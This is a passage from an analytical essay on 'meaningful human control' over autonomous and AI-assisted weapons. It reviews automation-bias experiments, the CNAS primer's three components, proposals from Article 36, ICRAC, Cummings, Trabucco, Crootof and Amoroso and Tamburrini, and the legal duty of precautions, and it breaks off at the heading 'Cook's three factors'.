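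Professional experience helps people resist a machine's errors, but perhaps less than one would hope. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists graded 82 percent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 46 percent when it was wrong. The least experienced fell from 80 percent to 20. All of them had the scan in front of them, so an accurate log would have shown a qualified expert examining every case.

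Training people to use AI does not guarantee that they will catch its errors either. In 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on AI. Half could consult error-free advice from a language model, and the other half got advice with deliberate errors in some cases. The first group scored 85 percent for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73 percent.

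A study of pathologists was more encouraging. Emely Rosbach and colleagues (2025) asked 28 of them to estimate the share of tumor cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI's advice. They abandoned a correct first answer after wrong advice in 7 percent of cases, and the advice improved their estimates on average. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, though it seemed to make the resulting errors worse. If that holds for targeting, giving an officer more than 20 seconds would not by itself stop approval from becoming a formality.

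The figures from these experiments are not directly comparable, because the tasks and the ways of counting errors differ. Forming a view before seeing the machine's answer may have protected the pathologists, but it did little for the people in the drone simulation, who could no longer see the evidence. In every experiment with planted errors, wrong advice led some people, but not all, to make mistakes they could have avoided. None of these experiments involved military officers choosing real targets, with real intelligence files and a superior waiting for the answer.

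### When reviewers do catch errors

Incidents give a distorted picture of human review because successes leave little trace. If an officer notices that a target is a school and refuses, there is no strike and usually no news report. One success did become public. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more missiles, and ground radar showed nothing.

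*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2020) is a field study of staff at an American child-abuse hotline who decided which calls to investigate. A program gave them a risk score for each call, but a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. The staff did not know about the fault, yet they were less likely to follow the program's recommendation when the score was wrong, even where departing from it required a supervisor's approval.

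The hotline staff and Petrov had information that did not come from the machine, and they were in a position to act on it. The staff had heard about the family from the caller and could look up its records. Petrov had the radar and a view of how a nuclear war would begin. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had very little independent information. The analyst who noticed the school in Minab had such information seven years before the strike, but had no working way to get it to the people who would approve the target. So people can catch a machine's errors, but the conditions that let them do so are easy to leave out.

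### Rules that assume people can do the job

Governments often write rules as though those conditions were always present. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies from around the world on the use of algorithms in areas such as policing, courts and welfare. Some restrict decisions made by a machine alone, some require that an official be free to override the algorithm, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful".

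Green compared these policies with the research on how people use algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect. They defer to bad advice, and when they override an algorithm, they often reject good advice. Asking for "meaningful" involvement does not fix this unless someone has shown that people can provide it. Green adds that such policies let agencies and vendors shift responsibility onto front-line staff.

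He proposes moving the burden from the individual reviewer to the institution. An agency that wants to use an algorithm would first have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public, or a body accountable to it, would then review the agency's case and could reject it before the system was used.

Testing the people who approve decisions could work fairly well for weapons. Before fielding a system, a military could test its own officers on realistic files that include planted errors, much as Dratsch and colleagues tested radiologists. Public comment would be harder to arrange, since no government will publish its targeting methods. A legislative committee with security clearance might review them on the public's behalf, but it would need access to the test results, and Congress has so far had trouble getting answers about Minab.

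## The defense analysts' primer and its three components

One of the earliest detailed definitions of meaningful human control also requires testing, but of the weapon rather than its operators, who need only be properly trained. It comes from the primer that Horowitz and Scharre wrote for CNAS in March 2015, a month before the second CCW meeting on autonomous weapons. They had warned that the phrase might only start an argument about what "meaningful" means, and they tried to settle that argument by looking at how people already controlled weapons.

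### Starting from weapons already in use

They had two reasons for starting there. Governments will not adopt a definition that outlaws weapons they already use without controversy, least of all weapons that make civilian deaths less likely. And if a definition implies that meaningful control has hardly ever existed in war, it can't help anyone see what autonomous weapons would change.

Their survey covers fighting on land, in the air and at sea, and the important decision comes at a different point each time. Soldiers entering a room decide for themselves whether to fire, but a senior commander wrote their rules and a local commander authorized the mission. A pilot bombing a fixed target may have had no part in choosing it, because lawyers, staff officers and commanders did that beforehand. If a controller on the ground is directing an air strike in support of troops, the main responsibility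 may lie with the controller. Horowitz and Scharre thought that all these people had meaningful control in some sense, and found three things that their situations had in common:

1. The operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
3. The weapon's design and testing, and the operators' training, give them effective control over it.

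Nobody in the chain needs to know everything. One person can choose the target and another can release the weapon, and each answers for their own part. Horowitz and Scharre add that relying on others must not become "blind trust", but they have other people in mind. An analyst who chose the target can answer for that choice, whereas an officer who relies on software may be trusting a judgement that nobody made.

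CNAS's *Statement to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015) presented the components to diplomats that April and added that testing should take place in a realistic operating environment. It said the components described how people control today's weapons, and it took no position on whether the CCW should adopt the concept. The components were therefore not drafted as a legal test, which may explain some of the loose wording that causes problems when people use them as one.

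### Existing law or a new rule

The primer distinguishes two views of what meaningful human control is for. On the narrower view, it is a principle for designing and using weapons so that people can comply with IHL, and it adds no new duty. On the view that Horowitz and Scharre call "maximalist", it is a separate rule with the same standing as distinction and proportionality. A weapon could then satisfy all the existing rules and still be illegal because nobody had meaningful control over it. Some maximalists say the rule was always implicit in the law but didn't need to be spelled out while every use of force required a direct human act.

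Suppose the software behind the button and the light never makes a mistake, so every shot hits a lawful target. A maximalist would still consider the operator's unthinking approval a breach. On the narrower view, it is harder to say what has gone wrong, unless IHL itself requires a person to make the judgment.

Article 36 thinks it does. In its 2016 background paper, it points out that the rules on precautions are addressed to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", meaning people. A machine programmed to fire at certain heat patterns is carrying out a process whose results a commander has tried to predict, not applying the law. If that is right, the two views are closer than they look, because an operator who judges nothing has failed a legal duty even when the shot is a good one.

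Horowitz and Scharre did not choose between the two views, but their position is close to the narrower one. They defined sufficient information by reference to lawfulness and said that the concept's main purpose should be to help people comply with international law. They also thought that enough information would ensure moral responsibility. That seems hasty, because information makes a moral judgement possible but the officer still has to make it.

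### Two other lists, and the catapult

Article 36's 2013 list is more specific about what the operator must know. It includes the target's surroundings, why a particular object was suggested as a target, the mission's aims, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects. The other two items are a positive human action to start the attack, and accountability for the people who assessed the information and carried out the attack.

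By 2016 the group had added that the machine should be predictable, reliable and transparent enough for the people who use it to understand. The user should have accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context, including what kinds of object the sensors will treat as a target and whether the warhead scatters fragments over a wide area. The group also called for timely human judgement and action, with some potential to intervene later, and for accountability "to a certain standard".

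The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts that has pressed governments to act since 2009, set stricter requirements. Its "minimum necessary standards" of May 2014, which Horowitz and Scharre reproduce, require a commander to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and be able to respond to any changes since the attack was planned. The commander must take an active mental part in the attack, with enough time to think about the target, the need for the attack and its likely and accidental effects. There must also be a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly.

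Horowitz and Scharre objected that this would outlaw whole classes of weapons going back to the sling and stone. People have attacked without perfect knowledge of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and nobody can call back a rock after throwing it. Horowitz and Scharre preferred Article 36's word, "adequate".

The primer is right about "full", a standard no commander could meet. Its catapult example is a weaker argument against an abort option, because a stone is in the air for seconds and a weapon like the Harpy can search for hours. Article 36 takes a more flexible position. In a given environment, a weapon that operates over a larger area or for longer is less predictable, and what the commander knew at launch goes out of date. A weapon that runs for a long time may therefore need some way to stop it, while a bullet doesn't.

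The robot arms control committee did not give up the word "full". In a later statement to diplomats, Asaro asked for full awareness "for each and every attack". Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, also kept it, and added a scale with five levels of control:

1. A human deliberates about the target before starting any attack.
2. A program lists targets and a human chooses among them.
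3. A program selects a target and a human must approve it.
4. A program selects a target and a human has a limited time to veto it.
5. A program selects the target and attacks without human involvement.

Noel Sharkey, who chairs the committee, calls human deliberation the ideal. He would also accept choosing from a list if the operator has time to deliberate properly, but nothing else. He therefore rejects having a person approve a target that a machine has selected, which most governments would call a human in the loop. His evidence is an experiment by the engineer Mary Cummings on an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. Operators who had to approve the computer's recommendations were significantly less accurate when the recommendations were wrong.

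Whether the officer has an independent source of information may matter more than Sharkey's distinction between showing one target and showing several. He admits that people given a ranked list may simply take the top target, which would be much the same as approving a single one. The staff of the child-abuse hotline did resist wrong scores, because they had information of their own.

### The components applied to six cases

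The primer's example of control through instruments is a missile shot beyond visual range. Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot, describes the job in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). She had to bring a radar-guided missile close to an enemy aircraft, give it an initial guess at the target's location, wait for its radar to lock on, and get away. The pilot makes a conscious decision, knows how the missile behaves, and has a fairly narrow question to answer, so Horowitz and Scharre can reasonably say that all three components are present.

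In 1994, American F-15 pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. Cummings recounts that someone on the radar plane overhead had cleared the helicopters to enter the zone, but a colleague on the same plane who was talking to the F-15s did not know. The pilots made a conscious decision, but whether they had sufficient information depends on how the primer is read. Its wording requires enough information to *ensure* that an attack is lawful, which these pilots lacked. On that reading, every honest mistake about a target is a loss of control, and the standard is nearly as unrealistic as "full" awareness. Elsewhere in the primer, Horowitz and Scharre ask only for enough to make "an informed decision" about lawfulness. They presumably meant this milder version, which allows for people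 who have control and still make mistakes.

The *ship's automatic defense* fits the components only if the decision being judged is the one to switch it on. The crew then know where the ship is, what kinds of object will set the system off and what else is likely to be in the area, but they know nothing about the particular missile, so they must rely mostly on testing. Norway (2014), in *CCW Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, defended such weapons, arguing that tight limits in space and time ensure meaningful control. The robot arms control committee's list seems to rule them out, since nobody deliberates about each target. But Sauer (2014), speaking for the committee in *ICRAC closing statement to the 2014 UN CCW Expert Meeting*, allowed that a ban might exempt purely defensive automated systems. Davidovic, writing in War on the Rocks, uses ship defense as a case that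 works better without a human in the loop.

Once switching on counts as the decision, though, the same reasoning can be applied to a weapon that hunts radars over a wide area of land for half a day. A commander launches it consciously, knows what it looks for, has read the test reports and knows something about the area. Norway would sensibly answer that the area is too large and the time too long, but the three components don't limit either.

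Of the four imaginary approvers, the *button-and-light operator* fails, as Horowitz and Scharre intended. The operator is conscious but not informed.

Whether *the officer with a full file and 20 seconds* passes depends on what it means to "have" information. If having the file is enough, the officer has sufficient information, and a state that wanted to keep the 20-second limit would say that it is enough. The robot arms control committee's list handles this case better because it includes enough time to deliberate.

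*The officer who cannot refuse* shows a gap in all the lists. The officer is informed, conscious and trained, and she knows enough to see that the strike is probably unlawful. The only word in the components that might help her is "decisions", if a signature she has no power to withhold doesn't count as a decision. The committee's abort option doesn't help her if her superior won't let her use it, and accountability makes her position worse. Article 36 wrote in its 2013 paper that choosing to comply with the law has value only if the person is free to choose otherwise, but it was making a point about machines, and the list doesn't include it.

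The officer who sees only the machine's summary has sufficient information about what is on her screen, but may not have it about the building itself. Article 36's 2013 list is better here than the primer's components because it entitles her to know why the software proposed this object as a target. Even that might not save the school bus if the developers have also removed the confusing detail from the explanation.

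### What a state could show on paper

A state could produce a document for each component, but none of the documents would mean anything on its own.

| Component | What a state could file | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Informed, conscious decisions | Signed approvals stating that an officer reviewed each target | Officers refuse bad targets, and keep their posts when they do |
| Sufficient information | A complete target file with a lawyer's signature | The file is correct and current, and the officer has taken it in |
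| A tested weapon | A certificate from its trials | The weapon makes few errors in conditions like those of the war |
| Trained operators | Course records | Operators notice when the system is wrong |

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would have had the right training records, but their training had not prepared them for false alarms. Whoever approved the strike on the school in Minab may have had a file that was otherwise in order, but the databases behind it were years out of date.

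Testing and training are the hardest components to fake, at least if an outside examiner runs the test. The examiner can repeat a trial, plant errors in it and count how many the operators catch, before anyone uses the weapon in combat. The examiner can also check a target file against a recent satellite image. It is easiest to claim on paper that an officer made an informed, conscious decision, though that is what the word "meaningful" was supposed to describe.

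The components require "effective control" but still don't say how many errors a system may make, or how many of them an operator must catch. A government could set its own standard, and set it low. But if it announced that its officers catch nine in ten wrong targets, that claim could be shown to be false, unlike a claim that their approvals are informed.

### Whether current practice is a safe benchmark

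If today's approvals are already partly nominal, a definition of meaningful control based on them may allow the rubber-stamping it is meant to exclude. In 2016, Roff and Moyes listed as an unresolved question how far current practice should shape expectations for the future, given that people's control over existing weapons already has limits.

Air defense is the main reason for worry. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, listed 28 air defense systems with automated or autonomous features and studied some well-known failures, including the downing of an airliner over Iran in January 2020. They concluded that decades of developing, testing and using these systems had gradually reduced meaningful human control in particular situations and set bad precedents for what counts as meaningful. The precedents are widespread. Researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research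 Institute estimated that 89 states operate air defense systems, according to Drone Wars UK's *Meaning-less human control* (2021), a summary of the same report.

This can happen without anyone deciding to lower the standard. An essay in E-International Relations argues that practices of warfare that compromise human control come to be accepted, and that such small changes are likely to alter the norms on the use of force. Bode (2025) notes that "a sufficient level of human control" has become a recognised principle in several international initiatives. What that principle requires depends largely on what people have come to regard as sufficient.

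The primer gives some support to the worry. Horowitz and Scharre count automatic defensive systems among their examples of meaningful control, and say that these have existed for decades without raising significant questions about legality. But a footnote on the accountability gap gives the Patriot shootdowns as its real-world example. Patriot protects bases against short-warning air attacks, so it fits their own description of an automatic defensive system. The primer therefore uses the same sort of weapon as an example of both meaningful control and a failure of control.

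Horowitz and Scharre would probably reply that they approved no weapon by name. They drew their conditions from existing practice, but anyone can use those conditions to criticize it. If a Patriot crew did not understand when the system would be wrong, the crew lacked effective control, however many armies own the system. They might add that they started from weapons used without controversy, so a scandal is a reason to stop counting a practice among them. No navy would sign a standard that prohibited automatic defenses, because it would leave sailors unable to stop incoming missiles.

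The reply is partly fair, but the primer describes what operators are supposed to know and do, and offers no evidence that they did it. It states that people make informed decisions in all of its examples, but no survey of crews or trial with planted errors supports this. "Without controversy" is also a weak filter for practices that outsiders can't see. Officers had been checking targets for 20 seconds at a time before a journalist reported it, and the practice couldn't cause public controversy until then. A primer written today using the same method would have to consider target-recommendation software, and its conclusion would depend on whether it relied on military manuals or on people who had done the job.

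### Control at what level

Horowitz and Scharre did not say which kind of control has to be meaningful, and that omission could undermine the rest of their account. A commander who sets the rules of engagement, a commander who orders a particular attack and an engineer who designs the weapon all exercise some kind of control. Horowitz and Scharre asked whether meaningful control is required over individual attacks, why or why not, and how the choice would affect accountability, moral responsibility and controllability.

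Whether the Israeli army's target-marking system, Lavender, satisfies the primer's components depends on the level at which it is judged. According to the press report on Lavender, intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred of its choices and found about 90 percent to be correct, and the army then approved wider use of its lists. Whoever gave that approval made a conscious decision, informed by a test. The components look more or less satisfied at that level, but not at the level of the officer who checked whether each target was male. A state could accept the primer's definition and choose to apply it at the level where it does well.

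Roff and Moyes would not allow the choice. They apply the requirement at the tactical level of the single attack, the lowest level at which somebody has to make a legal judgement, and say that orders from an operational or strategic commander cannot stand in for it. They would not let a weapon go on from one attack to the next unless a person has judged the new attack and ordered the weapon to proceed.

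Article 36's reason is that if commanders applied the law only to whole operations, an operation could be acceptable overall while containing many attacks that were illegal on their own. People can also assess the risk to civilians more accurately when an attack is short and covers a small area. The argument is about whether the law applies to each attack or only to the whole operation, so it doesn't depend on how good the machine is.

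But the single attack is not a fixed unit either. Everyone agrees that one attack can involve several shots at several objects. Roff and Moyes acknowledge that it is partly open how far apart those objects can be and how long the attack can last. They want the requirement of human control to counter any widening of the term. This is somewhat circular, because "meaningful" then has to limit what counts as an attack, while "attack" defines what the control is over. The requirement still excludes the worst case, because nobody could call strikes on a hundred unrelated buildings in different towns one attack without openly redefining the word.

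### Looking past the last approver

Cummings calls meaningful human control ill-defined and possibly a red herring. The term might mean that a person launches the weapon, perhaps from 4,000 miles away, or that someone watches it until impact and can abort. People do such jobs badly under stress, and even someone paying perfect attention needs about half a second to see a problem and act.

She proposes *meaningful human certification*, in two layers. In the strategic layer, people decide in advance which targets are legitimate and under what conditions. In the design layer, the manufacturer and the military must prove by rigorous testing that the weapon identifies and engages such targets better than humans would in similar circumstances, and that it can withstand hacking. She would also end the rule that protects American weapons manufacturers from liability for battlefield accidents. She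 thinks the Tomahawk already qualifies for fixed, well-mapped targets. In 2019 she thought that weapons relying on machine learning to find moving targets fell far short of qualifying, though her scheme doesn't depend on their continuing to fall short.

The design layer improves on "informed" and "sufficient" because its standard, "better than a human in similar circumstances", is a claim about error rates that a test can refute. People can still argue about which human and which circumstances.

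Cummings's own example shows why the strategic layer is less convincing. In May 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade instead of the intended supply warehouse, killing three journalists and injuring more than 20 people. The CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and a flawed review missed the mistake even though nobody was rushed and the target wasn't moving. Cummings says that mistakes at this stage at least leave a clear line of accountability. She may be right, but certifying a target in advance only gives people time to judge it and doesn't ensure that they do. A chain of reviewers who each assume that someone else has checked the map can be as much of a rubber stamp as a tired officer at a screen.

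Lena Trabucco, a scholar of international law, takes an even broader view of control. Her essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point opens with an imaginary drone strike. The drone finds enemy forces in a vehicle, predicts that they will reach a residential area in 15 seconds, and requests permission to fire. With three seconds left, the operator is still thinking, but the drone fires anyway and kills six noncombatants. Trabucco says asking whether the operator had meaningful control is the wrong question. The developers set the limits of the drone's behavior, and a campaign planner authorized it to strike in remote areas. She would look for control in three stages of a weapon's life: design and development, operational planning, and the engagement itself.

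She criticizes Article 36's first list. She argues that the law already requires commanders to gather information, that requiring a positive action for each attack gives up the speed that autonomy offers, and that accountability comes too late to affect what the weapon does. To be meaningful, she says, control must affect the system's behavior. Her point about accountability is too simple because, as Roff and Moyes point out, people who expect to answer for a strike may take more care beforehand. But requiring an effect is useful because it directs attention to the person whose different choice would have changed what happened. In her example, that was whoever decided that the drone should fire if it got no answer. That choice would not appear in the operator's log, but it must have left a trace in the design documents.

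The life-cycle view also reveals problems in arrangements that look fine at the moment of approval. Trabucco notes that an operator may respond differently to a display showing a 95 percent chance that the target is an enemy than to one emphasizing the 5 percent chance that it isn't. If an officer sees only the machine's summary, whoever chose the display partly shapes the officer's decision.

Yet Trabucco does not claim that control exists at one stage more than another, or that all the stages together amount to it. She calls meaningful human control "a moving target". This position would make it easy for a government to avoid saying which stage counts.

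Roff's view also has layers, but in its original form it is stricter. Roff and Moyes's 2016 briefing divides control into what people do before a war (design, acquisition and training), during it (command over attacks) and after it (accountability). The layers support one another, but none can replace a human judgement about the individual attack. Roff's 2024 essay for CERL emphasises delegation. People in a chain of command may pass on some of their authority, and the hard question about autonomous weapons is what they may delegate. She considers it wrong-headed to prefer an unguided bomb to a more accurate autonomous weapon just because a human released the bomb. This is a good argument against valuing human release of a weapon for its own sake, but it leaves open how much of the judgement people may delegate to the machine.

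An obvious objection to all three proposals is that they spread the vagueness across more people. If nobody can say when one officer is sufficiently informed, it will be no easier to say when a designer, a trainer, a planner and a commander are. Involving more people also raises the "many hands" problem that Trabucco mentions, in which so many people contribute to a system that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. Minab may be an example, since Central Command's staff and Palantir each seem to have relied on the other to catch old intelligence.

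How damaging the complaint is depends on whether a state must show control at every stage or at just one. If one is enough, adding stages weakens the requirement, because a state with careless approvals can point to careful design. If every stage must pass separately, each added stage is another chance to fail. Roff and Moyes come closest to requiring every stage. Cummings requires both of her certifications but would let a certified weapon complete its task without a human watching. Trabucco leaves the question open.

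The earlier stages also tend to leave better evidence. A designer's choice of what happens when the operator does not answer is written down, applies to every strike and can be tested repeatedly in a simulator. None of this is true of an officer's state of mind during 20 seconds on a busy night. So although the vagueness spreads to more people, some of them are much easier to check than the officer.

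## Legal scholars' proposals for a minimum floor

Evidence about designers and trainers is useful only if there is a standard to judge it by. Some legal scholars use the existing law of armed conflict, which binds states however they interpret "meaningful". Others have written new minimum standards of control. Crootof's *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* relies on existing law rather than proposing a new standard, and her floor was not designed to rule out rubber stamps.

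### In defense of a vague rule

She first explains why states like the phrase. International law rests on consent, and governments often find it easier to accept a broad principle first and argue about its content later. For example, states that disagree about abortion and capital punishment can all accept a right to life. By 2016 so few states had objected to "meaningful human control" that some writers thought it was already binding custom, even though nobody had agreed what it required. At the 2015 CCW meeting, several states called the concept "too vague, subjective and unclear".

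Crootof replies that weapons law already contains two general bans that are about as vague. A weapon is illegal if it is indiscriminate by nature, meaning nobody could use it in a way that separates lawful targets from civilians. It is also illegal if it causes unnecessary suffering. Both bans clearly exclude some weapons and clearly allow others, but governments can disagree in good faith about the cases in between. Neither ban names a technology, so lawyers can apply both to weapons that nobody had thought of when states adopted the bans.

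Landmines are her example of the middle ground. Campaigners argued that anti-personnel mines were already illegal because they are inherently indiscriminate. The United States replied that "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves, were not unlawful as such. The example is less encouraging than she suggests, because the general ban on indiscriminate weapons did not settle the dispute. Banning anti-personnel mines by name took a separate treaty, which the United States did not sign. A government could keep its mines while professing respect for the general rule, and critics expect roughly the same to happen with "meaningful".

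She then argues that practice will define the phrase. States must review the legality of new weapons, and if their lawyers start asking whether people can meaningfully control each one, the answers will gradually make the phrase more concrete. But states judge themselves in these reviews, and practice can lower a standard as well as raise it, as Bode and Watts found with air defense.

### What the floor rules out

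Crootof sets one limit on how states may define meaningful human control. The rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions form an *interpretive floor*, which a definition may add to but not weaken. Human control usually supports these rules, because an operator with more control over an attack is better able to take precautions. Where they conflict, she says, any definition that puts control ahead of the safety of soldiers and civilians "must be rejected outright".

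The floor is therefore mainly an argument against strict readings of "meaningful". She objects to the robot arms control committee's list, which requires "full" awareness and an option to abort. According to the primer, the list would outlaw the catapult, and she adds a humanitarian objection. A defensive system may destroy an incoming missile before any human knows the missile exists, so requiring someone to think about it first could get people killed. She also imagines a commander choosing between a precision-guided weapon and a bomber with a pilot. The guided weapon is often more accurate, so it needs less force and endangers fewer civilians, and no pilot is at risk.

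Missile defense is the better of these examples. In the bomber case, a person chooses the target either way, so that example shows only that a human in the cockpit is not valuable in itself. It does not show that civilians would be safer if nobody judged the target.

The interpretive floor hardly constrains permissive readings of "meaningful human control." Her imaginary State Z thinks that having written the program is enough control. That reading takes nothing away from the law of targeting, which State Z must obey with or without the phrase. The same is true of a state that counts every click as meaningful. The floor therefore sets no minimum standard for control or for the quality of approval.

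Crootof's floor may also require more than the three rules it is made of. Those rules protect civilians, and the safety of the attacker's own troops matters only indirectly, for example when a commander decides which precautions are feasible. If Crootof means that a definition fails whenever it increases the risk to soldiers, she is asking for more than existing law does. States that gave up anti-personnel mines lost a weapon that protected their troops, and few people would say that this undermined humanitarian law. A treaty on human control could reasonably require a similar sacrifice.

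### Whether the duty of precautions covers an empty approval

One part of the floor might exclude nominal approval, even if the floor was not designed to do so. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify their targets, where "feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including the military circumstances. A committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the international war crimes tribunal called this duty "high but not absolute" and allowed commanders some discretion over how to use their resources. More generally, attackers must take "constant care" to spare civilians, but no treaty defines the term, as the lawyer Shin-Shin Hua explains in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (2020).

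Suppose that software marks 1,000 men and 100 of them are the wrong people, as in the earlier example based on Lavender. Suppose too that a five-minute check of who now uses each man's phone would expose half of the errors. Checking everyone would take about 83 hours, or about one long day for ten officers. An army that skipped the check to save a day would find it hard to argue that checking was not feasible, though an army under attack, or one whose targets would be gone within the hour, would have a better argument. So a lawyer could condemn this kind of rubber-stamping without using the word "meaningful". Because the duty is to check, the lawyer could do so even if a particular target turned out to be lawful.

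The four imaginary approvers come out differently:

- *The button-and-light operator* may break no rule. If a planner verified each target beforehand, the empty press at the end does no legal harm. If nobody verified the targets, the attack is unlawful because of the missing check, whoever pressed the button.
- *The officer with 20 seconds* is part of a breach if the army could have allowed more time at little military cost.
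- *The officer who cannot refuse* has the clearest case. She has concluded that the building is probably a school, and the law requires the people in charge to cancel an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one.
- *The officer who sees only a summary* may be doing all she can, but the army isn't. It had the detail that mattered and took it off her screen.

Existing law does better here than the critics' argument suggests. Its weakness is that "feasible" is another evaluative word, and the attacker is the first to apply it. A military can also make checking infeasible through its own decisions. Commanders who decide to strike a thousand targets in a day can say they had no time for a second check, and the law is unsettled on how far they can rely on time pressure they created.

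### War torts and shared responsibility

Even real control would not ensure that someone is criminally liable when an attack goes wrong. Crootof gives the example of a well-informed operator whose weapon does something unlawful. Nobody in that case acted willfully, so an accountability gap remains.

Nominal approval makes this gap wider. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, the general mental standard short of intent is knowledge, meaning awareness of the circumstances or of what will happen in the ordinary course of events. An officer who never opened the file can say he did not know the building was a school, but an officer who read everything and signed under pressure cannot. Criminal law on its own may therefore treat the officer who read the file more harshly than the one who did not.

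Crootof proposes *war torts* as a remedy. In domestic law, a tort is a wrong for which the victim can claim compensation even if nobody committed a crime. Under her international version, states would be liable for serious violations of humanitarian law. She aims to deter violations, improve how a state's fault is formally recognized, and compensate victims. A state could not avoid liability by naming the person who gave approval, so it would gain less from an empty approval. However, a rich state might simply pay the compensation. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* applies her diagnosis to cyber operations, where it is even harder to show that an individual intended the damage.

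Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, reject the idea that state liability could make up for a decline in criminal responsibility, because compensation repairs damage, whereas a criminal trial declares that someone did wrong. They quote the Nuremberg tribunal's remark that international crimes "are committed by men, not by abstract entities". This is a good reason to keep criminal trials, but it counts against war torts only if payments would replace trials that could otherwise take place, and in Crootof's example there is nobody to put on trial.

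The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) offers another way to close the gap. In a drone strike, an analyst identifies the target, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. All three contribute to a shared goal, so each is responsible for their own act and, jointly with the others, for the result. Militaries could write this joint responsibility into each role, with heavier penalties for commanders, and the unit itself might be criminally liable. An operator who approved a bad target would then not take the blame alone. Miller would still hold the officer who could not refuse partly responsible for signing. That seems fair if the superior who made her refusal pointless bears more of the responsibility.

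### Amoroso and Tamburrini's default rule

A minimum standard of control would apply before anything goes wrong. In 2019 the phrase was still "little more than an empty box", according to Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in *Filling the Empty Box*. Amoroso is an international lawyer and Tamburrini a philosopher of science. They fill the box by asking what the human is there to do, and derive three functions from the main arguments against autonomous weapons:

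1. As a *fail-safe actor*, the human prevents a malfunction from leading to an attack on civilians or to excessive harm.
2. As an *accountability attractor*, the human's role secures the legal conditions for holding someone criminally responsible if the weapon breaks the law.
3. As a *moral agency enactor*, the human ensures that a moral agent, and not a machine, takes decisions affecting people's lives, bodies and property.

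Control is meaningful only if it always fulfills all three. How much control that takes depends on the weapon's mission, where it operates and how it works, so Amoroso and Tamburrini reject any single formula. They criticize the Dutch government's view that control at the planning stage is enough, because conditions can change after a weapon such as the Harpy is launched. But banning all autonomy would outlaw systems such as Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets and has caused little legal controversy.

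These scholars propose a strict default with exceptions. They slightly modify Sharkey's five levels of human control and by default accept only the top two, in which a human picks the target or chooses among several that a program suggests. Any lower level requires an exception that states have agreed on internationally.

| Weapon and setting | Least human involvement allowed |
|---|---|
| No agreed exception | A human chooses among targets suggested by a program |
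| Targets that people already selected during planning | A human approves each attack after confirming that nothing relevant has changed |
| Human or inhabited targets in places without civilians, such as the high seas | A human approves each attack and can check for people who are wounded or surrendering |
| Purely defensive systems that fire only at objects such as incoming rockets | A human supervises and can veto |

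Full autonomy is unacceptable unless the limits on time and space are so tight that a human really makes the targeting decision. The case for the stricter levels of human control is stronger if a weapon loiters, learns or moves in a swarm.

One of their borderline cases is the British Brimstone missile, which in one mode searches for targets inside a "kill box" drawn by its operator. They would not exempt it, because the missile chooses what to hit inside the box. An earlier version that worked only in this mode did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had it modified to let a person select the target by laser.

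All four imaginary approvers approve a target that a machine selected, so none of them meets the default, however careful they are. The officer with 20 seconds might qualify for the exception for planned targets, if people chose the building days earlier and the officer knows it well. But the levels are easy to game. A developer could make the software show three targets and ask the officer to click one, which would satisfy the default without adding any judgement. An army might argue that officers who picked names from Lavender's lists were choosing among suggestions.

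The three functions are harder to get around. The button-and-light operator fulfills none of them. The officer who cannot refuse could easily be held accountable, because she knew what she was signing, but she cannot act as a fail-safe, so her approval fails too. The officer with the summary would benefit from two of the proposal's design requirements. *Interpretability* means giving operators access to the system's sources of information in a form they can absorb, and *explainability* means giving them the reasons for a proposed target. A display that hid the school bus would fail the interpretability requirement, even if the explanation sounded convincing.

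A veto can also fail to give a person real control. Miller distinguishes the physical possibility of overriding a weapon from the practicable possibility, which ordinarily requires enough time and information to make a reasonably reliable moral judgement. But when a very large number of attackers arrive at once, he would not require a separate judgement about each. He also considers a single attacker close to civilians, where the operator has no time for a reliable judgement but could prevent a massacre by letting the weapon fire. He thinks deployment might be justified even then, which implies that commanders may sometimes have good reason to use a weapon without meaningful control over each shot.

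The default rule best answers the worry about self-assessment because a state could not grant itself an exception. It would have to notify the other parties and give its legal and ethical reasons. Amoroso and Tamburrini contrast this with national weapons reviews, whose criteria can differ between countries or change within one. American policy at the time set sensible limits on autonomy but let senior officials override them.

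The drawback of this default is that it prohibits any system without an agreed exception. If states failed to agree on one for missile defense, Iron Dome would be illegal. Countries that rely on such systems would want their exceptions settled before they signed anything. The Red Cross committee's 2021 proposal instead bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and permits the rest under constraints. Even the stricter default would leave each army to judge for itself whether its officers were really choosing.

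### Cook's three factors

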